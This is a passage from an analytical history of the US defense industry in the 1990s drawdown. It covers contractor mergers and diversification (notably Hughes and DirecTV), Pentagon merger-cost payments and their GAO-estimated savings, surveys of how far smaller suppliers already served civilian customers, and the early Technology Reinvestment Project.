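The military share can also rise because civilian customers disappear. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins 2025) describes this happening in the 1980s. Airlines cut their orders while the Pentagon ordered more, and the military share of American aircraft production rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985. In 1981 the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had helped shipyards compete with foreign builders, and by 1985 the yards did 93 percent of their work for the military. Many contractors therefore began the drawdown unusually dependent on the Pentagon.

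### Two groups of contractors in 1996

Markusen, who had spent three years researching how companies were adjusting, sorted the large contractors into two groups in a May 1996 Christian Science Monitor article. Hughes, Rockwell and TRW had lowered their military share below 40 percent. She credited them with committing money and staff to turning aerospace and communications technology into civilian products. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Loral, Litton and McDonnell Douglas still had military shares above 70 percent and were using their cash to buy competitors.

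The table combines her ranges with the value of each company's Pentagon prime contracts in 1992. The contract values come from *Economic Darwinism in the Defense Industry* (Peck 1993), a master's thesis by a Marine Corps captain at the Naval Postgraduate School.

| Company | Pentagon prime contracts, 1992 ($ billions) | Military share of sales, 1996 | What happened to the military business |
|---|---|---|---|
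| Hughes, with its parent General Motors | 4.6 | Under 40% | Merged with Raytheon in 1997 |
| Rockwell | 1.3 | Under 40% | Boeing bought it in 1996 |
| TRW | Not in the top 15 | Under 40% | Northrop Grumman bought it in 2002 |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 7.2 | Over 70% | The two merged in 1995 |
| Northrop and Grumman | 7.0 | Over 70% | The two merged in 1994 |
| McDonnell Douglas | 5.6 | Over 70% | Merged with Boeing in 1997 |
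| Litton | 2.3 | Over 70% | Northrop Grumman bought it in 2001 |
| Loral | 1.7 | Over 70% | Lockheed Martin bought it in 1996 |

The companies that stayed in defense had far more military business to replace. Lockheed Martin's *1996 annual report* gives sales of $26.9 billion. Over 70 percent of that was military, or at least $19 billion. To bring the military share below 40 percent through civilian growth alone, the company would have needed at least $28 billion in civilian sales, more than its total sales at the time.

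Rockwell and TRW were also already in civilian markets before the drawdown. TRW had made car parts for decades, and Rockwell had bought Allen-Bradley, a maker of factory controls, in 1985. Both had the civilian managers, dealers and customers that most missile makers lacked. Markusen reports the two companies' defense shares for 1996 but not for the start of the drawdown, so the low 1996 figures are weak evidence that either company changed much during it.

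Many of the companies that ended up above 70 percent had also tried civilian markets. Peck classified the strategies of the 15 largest contractors in 1993 as expansion within defense, diversification, foreign sales or shrinking to core businesses. Eight companies were diversifying, including Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Loral and Northrop. Many were following several strategies at once. Peck found that the fit between a company's existing skills and the available markets most influenced its choice of strategy. He judged that none was in financial danger, because they had years of unfinished orders and were cutting costs aggressively. They therefore had the money to try civilian markets and could abandon those attempts without endangering the company.

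According to Markusen, companies needed two to seven years to change direction, and a takeover could interrupt the work. Northrop's purchase of Grumman ended Grumman's conversion efforts on Long Island. Loral's purchase of Librascope sidelined similar work near Los Angeles. Markusen was campaigning against merger subsidies, and she doesn't say how promising these projects were. But her point about timing is plausible, since a new owner with a large debt has little reason to wait five years for an unproven product.

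### How Hughes moved into satellite television

Hughes, a leading maker of missiles, radar and satellites, had the most celebrated record of any large contractor in moving into civilian markets. General Motors bought it in 1985 for $5.2 billion. Bischak wrote in Foreign Policy In Focus that Hughes cut its dependence on defense from 75 percent in 1990 to 40 percent in 1995 while its revenue grew faster than inflation. It also laid off more than 14,000 workers.

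The fall from 75 to 40 percent probably compares two different businesses. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Hughes got 80 percent of its revenue from defense in 1988 and 70 percent by mid-1991, and aimed for 50 percent by 1995. These figures appear to describe Hughes Aircraft, the part of the group that built weapons and satellites. The 75 percent figure for 1990 fits between the first two. The 40 percent describes Hughes Electronics, a larger group that also included Delco, which made electronics for General Motors cars. Aviation Week's *Third quarter earnings for Hughes lower than in 1995* reported that defense brought in 39.9 percent of the whole group's $3.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 1996.

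General Motors and its affiliates bought about a third of what Hughes sold in early 1997. Without those sales, the military share would have been nearly 60 percent. By this rough measure, Hughes moved toward civilian markets, but much of the reported fall in its military share came from counting car electronics sold within General Motors.

Hughes began by keeping its civilian and military work apart. Its chairman, Malcolm Currie, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that commercial projects placed inside a defense business would get bogged down in government paperwork and auditing. The Los Angeles Times article *Hughes Picks IBM Executive as CEO* described Hughes's diversification under Currie as the industry's most ambitious. In 1992 Hughes replaced Currie, who had reached retirement age, with C. Michael Armstrong, an IBM executive who had little experience with weapons.

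Armstrong at first wanted to expand everything, including defense. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992 and later bought CAE-Link, a maker of flight simulators. At one point 263 commercial projects were competing for funding. Michael Smith, then vice chairman, told the finance magazine CFO that managers examined each project and tried to kill the weak ones. Armstrong was especially keen on sensors that detect pollution from a distance, but his colleagues eventually persuaded him that the sensors had no long-term future, and Hughes dropped them. Advocates of planned conversion had recommended pollution control as one market for defense companies, but they thought it needed large public orders, which Hughes didn't have.

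DirecTV, which broadcast television by satellite, was much more successful. Hughes had worked with this kind of satellite for decades, so its managers worried less about the technology than about whether people would put an 18-inch dish on the roof and give up cable. Early customers paid about $650 for equipment and installation and could receive 175 channels. DirecTV had 3 million subscribers in 1996 and 8 million at the end of 1999, partly because Hughes had bought two competitors that year for $2.9 billion.

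The new business grew too slowly at first to make up for lost military orders. In early 1995, Hughes's total revenue fell even though its sales of car electronics and satellite services rose, according to Aviation Week's *Automotive, telecommunications fail to offset defense drop at Hughes*. By the end of the year, revenue was up just under 5 percent to a record, which Aviation Week's *Sales, profit records at Hughes Electronics, thanks to DirecTV* attributed to surging sales in space and telecommunications. The military share was therefore falling both because civilian sales were growing and because military sales were shrinking.

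### Why Hughes sold its military business

In 1995 Hughes's four top managers held a retreat where the head of each business presented a strategy. They saw that the military business would need an acquisition worth billions of dollars to keep up with its merging competitors. Roxanne Austin, then the company's controller, told CFO magazine that in defense they "had to be a buyer or a seller". Car electronics needed a similar acquisition, and the satellite ventures needed heavy investment. Hughes couldn't pay for all of this, and General Motors' board disliked the idea of putting more money into the consolidating defense industry.

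General Motors chose to sell Hughes's military business to Raytheon. Under the plan described in HE Holdings' *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-4 Registration Statement* (1997), the military business would borrow about $3.9 billion and leave the cash with the satellite business. General Motors would give its shareholders stock in the military business worth about $5.8 billion. That business would then merge with Raytheon, and the combined company would have to repay the debt. The transaction was worth about $9.8 billion and was designed to be free of federal income tax. The car electronics business went back to General Motors.

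Hughes's satellite business planned to use about $3 billion of the cash immediately to pay off debt, including $1.7 billion it owed General Motors for the purchase of the satellite operator PanAmSat. In effect, Raytheon's future military sales helped pay for Hughes's expansion into telecommunications.

Hughes got a very good price for its military business. The business had revenue of about $6.3 billion in 1996, according to Via Satellite's *The Hughes Legacy* (2000), and the price agreed in January 1997 was $9.5 billion, about one and a half times that. At about the same time, Lockheed Martin was spinning off several smaller former Loral businesses for roughly one year's revenue, Rhea (1997) reported in *Defense companies play musical chairs in military electronics*. Raytheon had earlier discussed paying less than $8 billion for the Hughes business, but then had to outbid Northrop Grumman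 at the height of the merger wave.

Raytheon soon accused Hughes of overstating the value of the business by more than $1 billion, which Hughes denied. An internal review by Raytheon's new management then led to $668 million in charges, and Raytheon's chief executive blamed much of the trouble on a failure to combine the businesses it had bought. Buying another weapons maker could therefore go badly too, although opponents of diversification often cited failed acquisitions of civilian companies.

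In January 2000 Hughes also agreed to sell its satellite factories to Boeing for $3.75 billion. It had planned to keep them, but by then its investors cared far more about the growth of DirecTV. Heavy spending to attract subscribers had turned a $251 million profit in 1998 into a $291 million loss in 1999, yet the company's share price rose.

Only a small part of Hughes's change of business was conversion in the narrow sense, although it was successful for the owners and a stock analyst told CFO magazine that the company was "a tremendous case of defense conversion". Most of the missile and radar operations went to Raytheon, many military workers lost their jobs, and DirecTV grew out of a satellite business that already had civilian customers.

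### A satellite venture that failed

Iridium, a satellite telephone network, had technical strengths similar to DirecTV's but far worse results. Motorola designed it, and Lockheed Martin and Raytheon both supplied equipment and invested. Iridium began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, after spending about $5 billion. New owners later bought the network for about $25 million.

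Iridium's satellites worked, but ordinary mobile phones had spread much faster than its planners had expected, and few people wanted to pay high prices for a bulky handset that worked poorly indoors. The contractors' engineering skills didn't help them predict demand. Hughes's managers had worried about the same risk of misjudging demand before they launched DirecTV. One success and one failure can't show how likely such projects were to succeed, but they show how much depended on customers even when the technology was sound.

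### General Dynamics and the decision to shrink

General Dynamics chose not to look for new civilian products. Peck classed it with the companies shrinking to their core businesses, along with General Electric, Grumman, Litton, McDonnell Douglas and Westinghouse.

Defense dependency, the military share of a company's business, is a poor measure of General Dynamics' sell-off. The company left the fighter, missile and space launcher markets and sold Cessna, its maker of light aircraft. It kept mainly submarines and tanks, so it became much smaller but remained almost completely military. A buyer such as Hughes became more military with every missile plant it acquired. A policy that rewarded companies for lowering their military share would not have rewarded General Dynamics for giving up most of its weapons business.

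General Dynamics returned to civilian aircraft in 1999 by buying Gulfstream, a maker of business jets. By then it had the money for a large purchase, and Gulfstream already had factories, sales staff and customers. Raytheon had likewise bought an established civilian company, Amana Refrigeration, in 1965.

### What drew contractors toward mergers

In July 1993 the Pentagon dropped a long-standing practice and let merged contractors charge part of their restructuring costs, such as severance pay, moving equipment and closing buildings, to military contracts. The policy covered contracts whose price depended on the contractor's costs, and it applied only if a Pentagon official expected the merger to save the department money or preserve an important military capability. Critics called it "payoffs for layoffs".

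Congress tightened the rule in 1994 by requiring a senior official to certify the expected savings. In 1996 it required the savings from most new mergers to be at least twice the costs. But Markusen pointed out that companies got no comparable help if they bought a civilian partner to learn about commercial markets. Even a modest payment for defense mergers put these civilian acquisitions at a disadvantage.

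But the payments were small relative to the companies receiving them. The Pentagon expected to pay about $406 million toward the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta, spread over several years. That total was 1.5 percent of the merged company's sales in 1996 alone. A payment of this size might have made an attractive merger slightly more attractive, but it seems unlikely to have made a promising civilian strategy a bad choice.

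Investors probably had more influence. Many preferred a "pure play", a company that operates in a single industry, because shareholders can diversify by buying stock in several companies and specialized companies are easier to value. After Hughes left defense, its managers had to persuade Wall Street firms to reassign it from their aerospace analysts to analysts who understood satellite communications. According to Markusen, investment bankers disparaged commercial ventures and were pressing Rockwell and TRW to sell their military divisions. Rockwell did so later that year.

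Investors rewarded specialization. Powers and Markusen found that shares in most contractors involved in mergers and sales did much better than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1990 and 1996. These returns help explain why managers with stock options didn't wait for civilian products that might take seven years to succeed, though share prices don't measure public benefit.

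Debt had begun to narrow contractors' choices before the Cold War ended. In the 1980s outside investors tried to take over both Lockheed and Martin Marietta. Mullins cites Norman Augustine's account that both companies stayed independent but ended up with more debt and a greater reliance on defense. Mergers in the 1990s added more debt. Lenders value predictable income, and a company can usually predict income from a weapon already in production much better than income from a new consumer product.

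Contractors could also replace Pentagon orders by selling arms abroad, which did not require learning a new business. Between 1985 and 1995 the world arms market shrank by more than half, but the American share grew from about a quarter to about a half, so American exports stayed roughly level. The federal government spent $7.8 billion promoting foreign arms sales in 1996–97, including loans, grants and surplus equipment for buyers. Powers and Markusen, who report these figures, thought the exports explained the surprising profits of several large contractors.

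Foreign arms sales helped American workers less, because buyers often insisted on making some of the weapons themselves or on selling other goods to the United States in return. These deals, known as offsets, rose from 35 to 80 percent of the value of military export contracts after 1993. But it was still much easier for a contractor's management to sell an existing fighter abroad than to design and sell a civilian product.

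### What the merger payments saved

GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) gives the most complete figures on seven mergers. The amounts below are the Pentagon's share of costs and savings. Expected savings cover 1993 to 2000, while payments and savings to date run only to the second half of 1997.

| Merger | Expected cost ($ millions) | Paid by late 1997 ($ millions) | Expected net savings ($ millions) | Estimated net savings by late 1997 ($ millions) |
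|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 405.9 | 49.7 | 2,269.9 | 1,356.9 |
| Hughes and General Dynamics' missile business | 132.5 | 121.4 | 373.3 | 384.4 |
| Northrop, Grumman and Vought | 46.7 | 17.5 | 216.7 | 95.5 |
| Martin Marietta and General Electric's aerospace business | 156.3 | 71.9 | 149.1 | 126.3 |
| Hughes and CAE-Link | 35.0 | 13.8 | 113.1 | 23.5 |
| Martin Marietta and General Dynamics' space business | 50.7 | 26.4 | 88.9 | 137.3 |
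| FMC's and Harsco's armored vehicle businesses | 29.1 | 14.0 | 50.6 | 23.6 |
| Total | 856.2 | 314.7 | 3,261.6 | 2,147.5 |

On these figures the Pentagon had already received about two-thirds of the savings it expected. But officials had mostly estimated the savings with the same methods they used to approve the mergers, and hadn't traced them through individual contracts. For Hughes's purchase of the missile business, the $505.8 million in savings "realized" before costs exactly matched a March 1997 estimate of the total.

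The savings were mainly future costs that the Pentagon expected to avoid. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* points out that contractors don't record avoided costs in their accounts. Any savings figure therefore depends on an estimate of what the companies would have spent without merging, just as the size of the peace dividend depends on the baseline used.

Lockheed Martin's baseline was too high in places. The company credited the merger with removing 1,153 support jobs from its missile and space division in 1995, but Lockheed had forecast before the merger that the division would lose 849 jobs that year. GAO calculated that this mistake might have overstated the savings by $170 million. Another $489 million of projected savings came from better business practices, some of which the division could have adopted without merging. GAO nevertheless found that restructuring at the divisions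 it studied had lowered costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nobody could show how much of this reached the government in lower prices. Martin Marietta gave the example of Navy test equipment, whose unit price fell 2 percent, from $1,270,524 before the company bought General Electric's aerospace business to $1,246,230 afterward. But the company had also gained experience in making the equipment, and its volume of other work had changed. Neither GAO nor Martin Marietta could separate these effects from the effect of the acquisition.

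The government also gave up savings because contractors took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to include them in the rates they used for pricing. During that time, the Pentagon signed more than 600 fixed-price contracts and contract changes with them, worth about $3.9 billion. It rarely included a clause that would let it lower the price later. One official who included such a clause in a $48.5 million howitzer contract recovered $1.8 million.

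Other estimates of the subsidy's cost and value differ widely. Bischak's brief for Foreign Policy In Focus put the cost to taxpayers at $1.8 billion, nearly six times what GAO found the Pentagon had paid on these seven mergers by late 1997. He may have included costs that companies had claimed or planned, or counted more mergers. Powers and Markusen wrote that, according to GAO's findings, the savings were only 15 to 25 percent of what companies had promised. They cited GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997), the same report whose summary put the return at nearly $2 for every dollar paid. Both findings could be true, because a merger can save more than it costs before it delivers all the savings its managers promised.

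The Pentagon's savings also weren't all savings to the economy as a whole, because part of them came from laying off workers, who bore costs that these accounts don't include. Gholz and Sapolsky found that the mergers left much of the surplus production capacity in place.

### Whether the Pentagon caused the mergers

Mullins, a former adviser to a deputy secretary of defense who now works at Vanderbilt University, argues that the defense industry would have consolidated even without Perry's 1993 "Last Supper" with contractors, which is usually blamed for the mergers. Chrysler had already sold its tank business to General Dynamics in 1982, and a 1989 study estimated that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. According to a separate 1989 book by Jacques Gansler, the top four companies in several markets controlled almost all the business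 that year, including 97 percent of the market for fighter aircraft.

In 1992 Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's head of purchasing under Bush, had also told executives that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not choose the survivors. Perry gave a similar message a year later, but he encouraged the mergers and offered to pay some of the costs.

Mullins also relies on statistical work. Nayantara Hensel found that defense mergers followed the number of mergers in the whole economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield later concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's explicit approval.

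The order of events supports part of this argument. Before the dinner, General Dynamics had already begun selling its businesses, and Martin Marietta had agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division. The payments were also small, which suggests they weren't decisive. But a correlation with other mergers mainly helps explain the timing of the defense mergers. It can't show whether Lockheed Martin would have become as large if the government had opposed more of its deals. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the process and helped some mergers avoid antitrust challenges they deserved.

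The government could stop a merger when it wanted to. In 1998 Lockheed Martin gave up its attempt to buy Northrop Grumman after the administration turned against the deal. By then the number of contractors that supplied two-thirds of the Pentagon's major purchases had fallen from 17 to 8.

Even if Mullins is right about the mergers, the government could have offered the same help to contractors that bought or partnered with commercial companies. It is uncertain whether many would have accepted, because investors and lenders would still have favored specialization.

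### Where the companies are now

The contractors that Markusen praised for diversifying did not stay diversified. Hughes, Rockwell and TRW all lost or sold their military businesses, which became parts of larger defense contractors. Northrop Grumman likewise bought Westinghouse's electronics business in 1996, three years after President Clinton presented his conversion plan at one of its plants.

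Among the large contractors of today, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman still sell almost entirely to governments. Three others have substantial civilian sales, but none of them got there mainly by converting weapons plants:

| Company | Main civilian business | How it got the business |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Airliners | Built them before and throughout the Cold War |
| General Dynamics | Gulfstream business jets | Bought the company in 1999 |
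| RTX, formerly Raytheon | Airliner engines and equipment | Merged with United Technologies in 2020 |

Boeing became more dependent on defense when it bought Rockwell's military business and McDonnell Douglas. Raytheon became much less dependent on defense by merging with a company that already made airliner engines. The merged company, RTX, also owns Rockwell's former cockpit electronics business, which had always served both military and civilian customers.

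The civilian halves of the divided companies ended up under separate ownership. Rockwell became Rockwell Automation, which makes factory controls, and TRW's car parts business eventually went to ZF, a German manufacturer. News Corp agreed in April 2003 to take a 34 percent stake in Hughes, according to *Hughes Electronics Corporation* (Baker, 2003). AT&T bought DirecTV in 2015, then sold it in stages to the investment firm TPG as viewers moved from satellite television to the internet.

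## How far smaller suppliers already worked for civilian customers

Most of the cost of a weapon goes to parts and materials that the prime contractor buys from other companies. Managers at the Fort Worth plant that built the F-16 fighter estimated that subcontractors received more than 70 percent of the cost of each aircraft. For General Electric's military jet engines, the share was about two-thirds. The record of the largest contractors therefore leaves out much of the defense industry.

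Maryellen Kelley of Carnegie Mellon University and Todd Watkins of Lehigh University report these estimates in *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?* (1998), along with the most thorough survey of the plants that did the work. Many writers on conversion believed that military and civilian production took place in separate plants, but Kelley and Watkins could find no rigorous test of this belief since 1962. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Technology Assessment funded their research, so they had less at stake than contractors or conversion campaigners.

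GAO cites a RAND study that found small suppliers to large military aircraft programs received only about 10 percent of the defense money that went to contractors. Much of the other subcontracting went to sizable companies.

### The 1991 survey

The survey covered 21 industries that do a lot of machining, the cutting and shaping of metal with precision tools. They included aircraft, missiles, car parts, farm machinery and jewelry. An industry qualified if it had at least 1 percent of all machining jobs in manufacturing and machining made up at least 10 percent of its production jobs. These industries supplied about half the durable goods that the military bought, directly or indirectly.

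Kelley and a colleague had chosen the plants from a 1984 commercial directory for an earlier survey. They divided the plants into five groups by size, from fewer than 20 workers to 250 or more, and picked the same number from each group to get enough large plants to study. They weighted the answers to represent all plants in the 21 industries. In 1991 Kelley and Watkins surveyed 1,124 of these plants again, with a response rate of 91 percent. They based their results on the 973 that were still in manufacturing and still did machining.

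An estimated 48.8 percent of plants, or nearly 40,000 nationwide, did some defense work. A 1988 Census Bureau survey of about 10,000 plants found almost the same share, so the estimate is solid. The table shows how much the plants with defense work depended on it in 1990.

| Plants that did some defense work, 1990 | Result |
|---|---|
| Plants that sold only to other contractors, not directly to the Pentagon | 64.1% |
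| Military share of output at the median plant | 15% |
| Plants that sold more than half of their output to civilian customers | 80.4% |
| Military share of all the plants' combined output | 36.1% |
| Share of military output from plants at least 80 percent dependent on defense | 32.7% |

Kelley and Watkins found that plants owned by multi-plant companies were no more likely to specialize in defense than single-plant companies, even though a company with several plants could have put all its military work in one of them.

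### Counting plants and counting output

The industry looks more civilian if one counts the plants in the survey than if one counts the military goods they made. Suppose ten plants each sell $10 million of goods a year. Eight sell 15 percent of their output to the military, and the other two sell 90 percent. Then 80 percent of the plants are mainly civilian, but the other two make 60 percent of the military goods ($18 million of $30 million).

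The real plants were less lopsided than this. Mainly civilian plants made more than half of the military goods, and plants at least 80 percent dependent on defense made just under a third. The median plant's military share was 15 percent, while the share for all the plants together was 36 percent, because a few very dependent plants raised the combined share but not the median.

Output better indicates how many jobs were at risk, because a plant's military employment depends on how much military work it does. The number of plants is more useful for estimating how many managers already knew how to sell to civilian customers. Kelley and Watkins wanted the government to concentrate its help on plants that depended heavily on the military. By their count, these were fewer than one in ten plants in the 21 industries, or about 7,800.

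### Shared production on the shop floor

Kelley and Watkins also visited plants to check whether military and civilian work took place side by side. Electroid, in Springfield, New Jersey, employed about 100 people and made clutches and brakes for packaging machines, photocopiers, Apache helicopters and the turret of the M1 tank. Its nuclear, aerospace and military customers demanded tighter tolerances and more inspection than its other customers, so the company treated them as one group, which accounted for 15 to 20 percent of sales.

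The plant moved parts for this group in blue plastic bins and all other parts in tan ones. The blue bins reminded workers to follow the detailed written instructions that came with the stricter jobs. Otherwise the same people used the same machines for everything, and a worker could spend an hour on a part for one of these demanding customers and the next on a part for industrial machinery.

Electroid became a defense contractor only in 1981, and most of its orders came from makers of industrial machinery. Its case shows that a civilian manufacturer can take on military work without building a separate plant, but not that a company with only military customers could take on civilian work in the same way.

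Tecknit, also in New Jersey, is a harder test because the military accounted for 50 to 60 percent of its business. It made materials that shield electronic equipment from interference, and its customers included Raytheon and Apple. Its military and civilian products differed only in the paperwork at final inspection.

But neither company made cheap goods in large numbers. Tecknit produced small batches, partly by hand, and Electroid avoided the car industry because of its high volumes and low profit margins. Their civilian customers wanted much the same kind of work as their military ones. This fits Weidenbaum's finding from the 1960s that contractors moved most easily to customers who bought advanced products in small quantities.

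Suppliers also had better equipment than critics of the defense industry expected. In the survey, 66 percent of plants with defense work used programmable machine tools, compared with 50 percent of purely civilian plants. Software controls these tools, so a plant can change products without rebuilding its machinery. Kelley and Watkins partly credited Pentagon programs that helped suppliers modernize. But prime contractors may have chosen shops that were already well equipped, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

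### What the survey left out

The figures are for sales in 1990, before most of the cuts. The survey shows that a plant making 15 percent of its sales to the military already had other customers, but not whether it later replaced the military orders or shrank by 15 percent.

Kelley and Watkins also left out shipbuilding, tanks, computers, communications equipment and most other electronics, so that they could compare plants that used similar machining processes. They thought their sample might exaggerate defense dependency, since it included 16 of the 20 industries with the highest military share of sales. But tanks and ships were among the most dependent products. Kelley and Watkins were careful not to extend their conclusions to the half of the industry they left out.

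The measure of military sales included only shipments to defense agencies and their prime contractors, so it could make some plants look more civilian than they were. A foundry that sold castings to another subcontractor might therefore appear to have no defense business, even if the castings ended up in a missile.

In a 1995 version of the study, which MIT News summarized, they also cautioned that the mixing of military and civilian work might have been due as much to the weakness of civilian manufacturers in the 1980s as to the abilities of defense contractors.

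### How suppliers fared as orders fell

Los Angeles had an unusually large concentration of aerospace companies, and they found it hard to depend less on the military. In *Technology and Jobs*, Flaming and Drayse (1994) surveyed 358 defense-related companies in the region for the Economic Roundtable, a local research group. Aerospace companies reported that the military share of their revenue had risen from 59 percent in 1991 to 65 percent in 1993. Flaming and Drayse concluded that civilian aircraft sales had apparently fallen even faster than military sales.

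The survey, which wasn't limited to small suppliers, shows that serving two markets protects a supplier only if its civilian customers keep buying when the military stops. A shop that makes parts for both fighters and airliners can lose both kinds of order at once.

Two-thirds of the companies' predictions about whether their employment would grow, hold steady or fall were wrong, usually because the companies had been too optimistic.

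A national survey of small companies was more encouraging, although it relied on their own judgments. Peterson, Webster and colleagues (1994) ran the survey for the Logistics Management Institute, a research organization under contract to the Defense Department, and reported it in *Capital Availability for Small Businesses with Dual-Use Applications*. They wrote to a random sample of small businesses that had sold directly to the Pentagon between 1988 and 1992. Of the 201 companies that rated their move into civilian work, 25 percent reported a high degree of success, 41 percent a moderate degree and 33 percent a low degree.

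These results probably make the change look easier than it was. Only about 21 percent of the companies that received the questionnaire answered it. Nearly a fifth of the questionnaires sent, 292 in all, were undeliverable, and some of the companies they were addressed to may have closed. Many of the companies that replied also had little to convert, since only 28 percent made more than half of their sales to the military.

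Finding a market was the most common difficulty, at 28 percent, slightly ahead of raising money, at 25 percent. About a quarter reported no difficulty at all. Peterson and colleagues therefore thought that advice and information would help small companies more than better access to capital would.

Civilian sales can tie up a lot of money. The Pentagon often paid contractors while work was in progress, and contractors usually made goods only after they had an order. A small company selling to civilians might have to build up stock, hand out samples and wait longer for payment. It would also have to pay for market research and advertising before it had any civilian revenue, and banks rarely lend for those purposes.

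In *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors*, a RAND study, Vernez, Dardia and colleagues (1996) followed 25 small suppliers in southern California through the cutbacks of 1989 to 1994. Electronics and materials companies generally replaced more of their lost revenue than machine shops and makers of aircraft parts did. So although the machining plants that Kelley and Watkins surveyed already had civilian customers, they may not have recovered easily. Few of the 25 companies used the federal conversion programs, but a fair number received money from California to retrain workers.

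In a January 1997 report, GAO found that 94 percent of a random sample of small California businesses that supplied large military aircraft programs were still operating in 1995, three years after the starting date. Another 3 percent had merged or been bought. Kelley and Watkins cited this as evidence that the supplier base had held up. But GAO gave no sample size with the figure, and the businesses' survival doesn't show that they converted to civilian work, because a business could have survived by laying off half its workers or by keeping its military orders.

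*Aerospace suppliers brace for defense spending cuts* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) includes a much gloomier estimate. Jack Kyser, an economist with an association of local governments, said that a quarter of southern California's defense suppliers went out of business in an earlier downturn, when the state lost 40 percent of its aerospace jobs. He may have been describing a longer period and a wider group of companies than GAO. Neither figure comes with the normal closure rate for small manufacturers, without which we can't tell how many closures the military cuts caused.

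### Small companies that looked for new customers

Switching to civilian customers could take a lot of work. Erik A. Electronics, a parts distributor in Monrovia, California, had grown to more than $4 million a year in sales, almost all of it to defense contractors. After revenue fell in 1992, its president, Al Harris, formed a team that made 2,000 to 3,000 sales calls a week. The state highway agency needed the same fuses and terminal boards as the contractors and became a customer. But Harris found that many companies didn't want new suppliers.

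The military share of the company's revenue fell from 90 to 75 percent in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minority Firms Feeling the Pinch Too* (1994). Harris expected sales to grow by more than 10 percent the next year, to about $4 million, which implies that they were then about $3.6 million. If the 90 percent share applied at the earlier peak, civilian sales had risen from about $400,000 to $900,000 while military sales had fallen by about $900,000, so the company had replaced only about half of its lost military business. It was also selling the same parts to new buyers, which is much simpler than developing a new product.

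Computer Circuit, in Gardena, did worse. It transferred circuit designs to film for manufacturers, and its main customer, Hughes, was moving work out of the state. Its sales fell by half and it laid off 20 workers. It found new customers among T-shirt designers, who needed their artwork on film for printing, but their orders of $25 or $50 were too small to replace government contracts worth $10,000 to $20,000 each.

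The Labor Department tried to help suppliers change before they laid people off. It awarded nine grants of $400,000 to $1 million each to local projects that combined business planning with worker training. The projects ran from early 1993 to the end of 1995, and some helped several companies. In Massachusetts, for example, a company that had made furniture for the military began selling to prisons and libraries.

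Powers and Markusen describe two union-management projects that had mixed results. Chandler-Evans, a Connecticut maker of engine controls, trained its workers and designed a new fuel pump. The pump hadn't found a market when they wrote, but sales of the company's other civilian products rose and it recalled some laid-off workers. At HR Textron in California, an attempt to adapt military control devices for civilian aircraft ended after its supporters in management moved to another site. Training there still helped raise productivity in one division by 20 percent.

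Both companies belonged to larger corporations, so they had more resources than an independent machine shop. Powers and Markusen supported this kind of training, and they didn't compare these plants with similar ones that received no help. The cases suggest that training can be worthwhile even when the new product fails, but without that comparison it's unclear how much of the improvement the training caused.

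### Why assembly plants were different

In a 1997 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Sapolsky and Gholz recommended Kelley and Watkins's work but called the conversion of defense plants a myth. These positions are compatible because a brake can go into a tank turret or a packaging machine, while a plant that assembles tanks would need an entirely different product to sell to civilians.

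The Newport News shipyard was building two aircraft carriers at $4 billion each, while a commercial tanker sold for about $40 million. The yard would have needed orders for about 200 tankers to match the carriers' value.

Sapolsky and Gholz also thought most suppliers had already adjusted because suppliers were too small to win protection from Congress, unlike the assembly plants that Sapolsky and Gholz wanted the government to buy out.

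The survey gives their distinction some support. Among plants that belonged to larger companies, 22.3 percent of those with prime contracts depended on defense for at least half of their sales, compared with 12.1 percent of those that were only subcontractors. The gap might have been wider if the survey had included shipyards and tank plants. Many of the plants with prime contracts also did not make complete weapons. Delroyd Worm Gear, for instance, sold replacement gears directly to the Navy, which provided only 5 to 10 percent of its business.

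A plant's product seems to have mattered more than its size. Vought's workforce of about 5,000 near Dallas made both tail sections for Boeing airliners and part of the wing of the B-2 bomber. Some assembly plants could also find civilian buyers if their product was similar to a civilian one. AM General, which built the Humvee for the Army, worked with its union to improve production and sell a civilian version. According to Powers and Markusen, this prevented 400 planned layoffs in South Bend, Indiana.

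Sapolsky and Gholz were probably too confident that suppliers could manage without help. Many suppliers had civilian customers, but the evidence from southern California suggests that sales to them often didn't make up for lost military orders. GAO also reported in 1997 that large contractors were using fewer suppliers. A small company could therefore lose its military work even if Congress kept the assembly plant open.

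## What the Technology Reinvestment Project achieved

Pentagon officials expected the dual-use research funded by the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) to help suppliers more than the companies that assembled weapons, according to Schmidt. William Anders, the chairman of General Dynamics, made a similar point about his company's products: "There's no such thing as a dual-use tank or a dual-use submarine."

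The program lasted less than four years. The evidence about its results is thin, and much of it comes from people who managed the projects or received the money.

### How a team won an award

The 1992 conversion act created eight small technology programs with slightly different rules, which the Clinton administration ran as a single program. A council of six agencies chose the projects: the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Transportation, NASA, and the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, led the council and managed the program.

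ARPA announced the first competition in March 1993, held briefings around the country, and published a formal call for proposals in mid-May with a deadline of July 23. Reviewers scored proposals on their technical merit, their value to national security and the economy, and their chance of leading to a commercial product.

Companies generally had to apply in teams, often with universities or government laboratories. Applicants also had to show that their technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. Each winning team negotiated an agreement with technical milestones and an end date. The law set a time limit for only three of the eight programs, but Stowsky writes in Issues in Science and Technology that ARPA gave every award a fixed term.

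Participants had to pay at least half of a project's cost, so they would lose their own money if it failed. Over the life of the program they put in an average of $1.33 for every federal dollar, or 57 percent of the total. But their real contribution could be smaller, because they could count staff time and the rental value of their equipment. Military contractors could also count some of their independent research, which the Pentagon already partly paid for.

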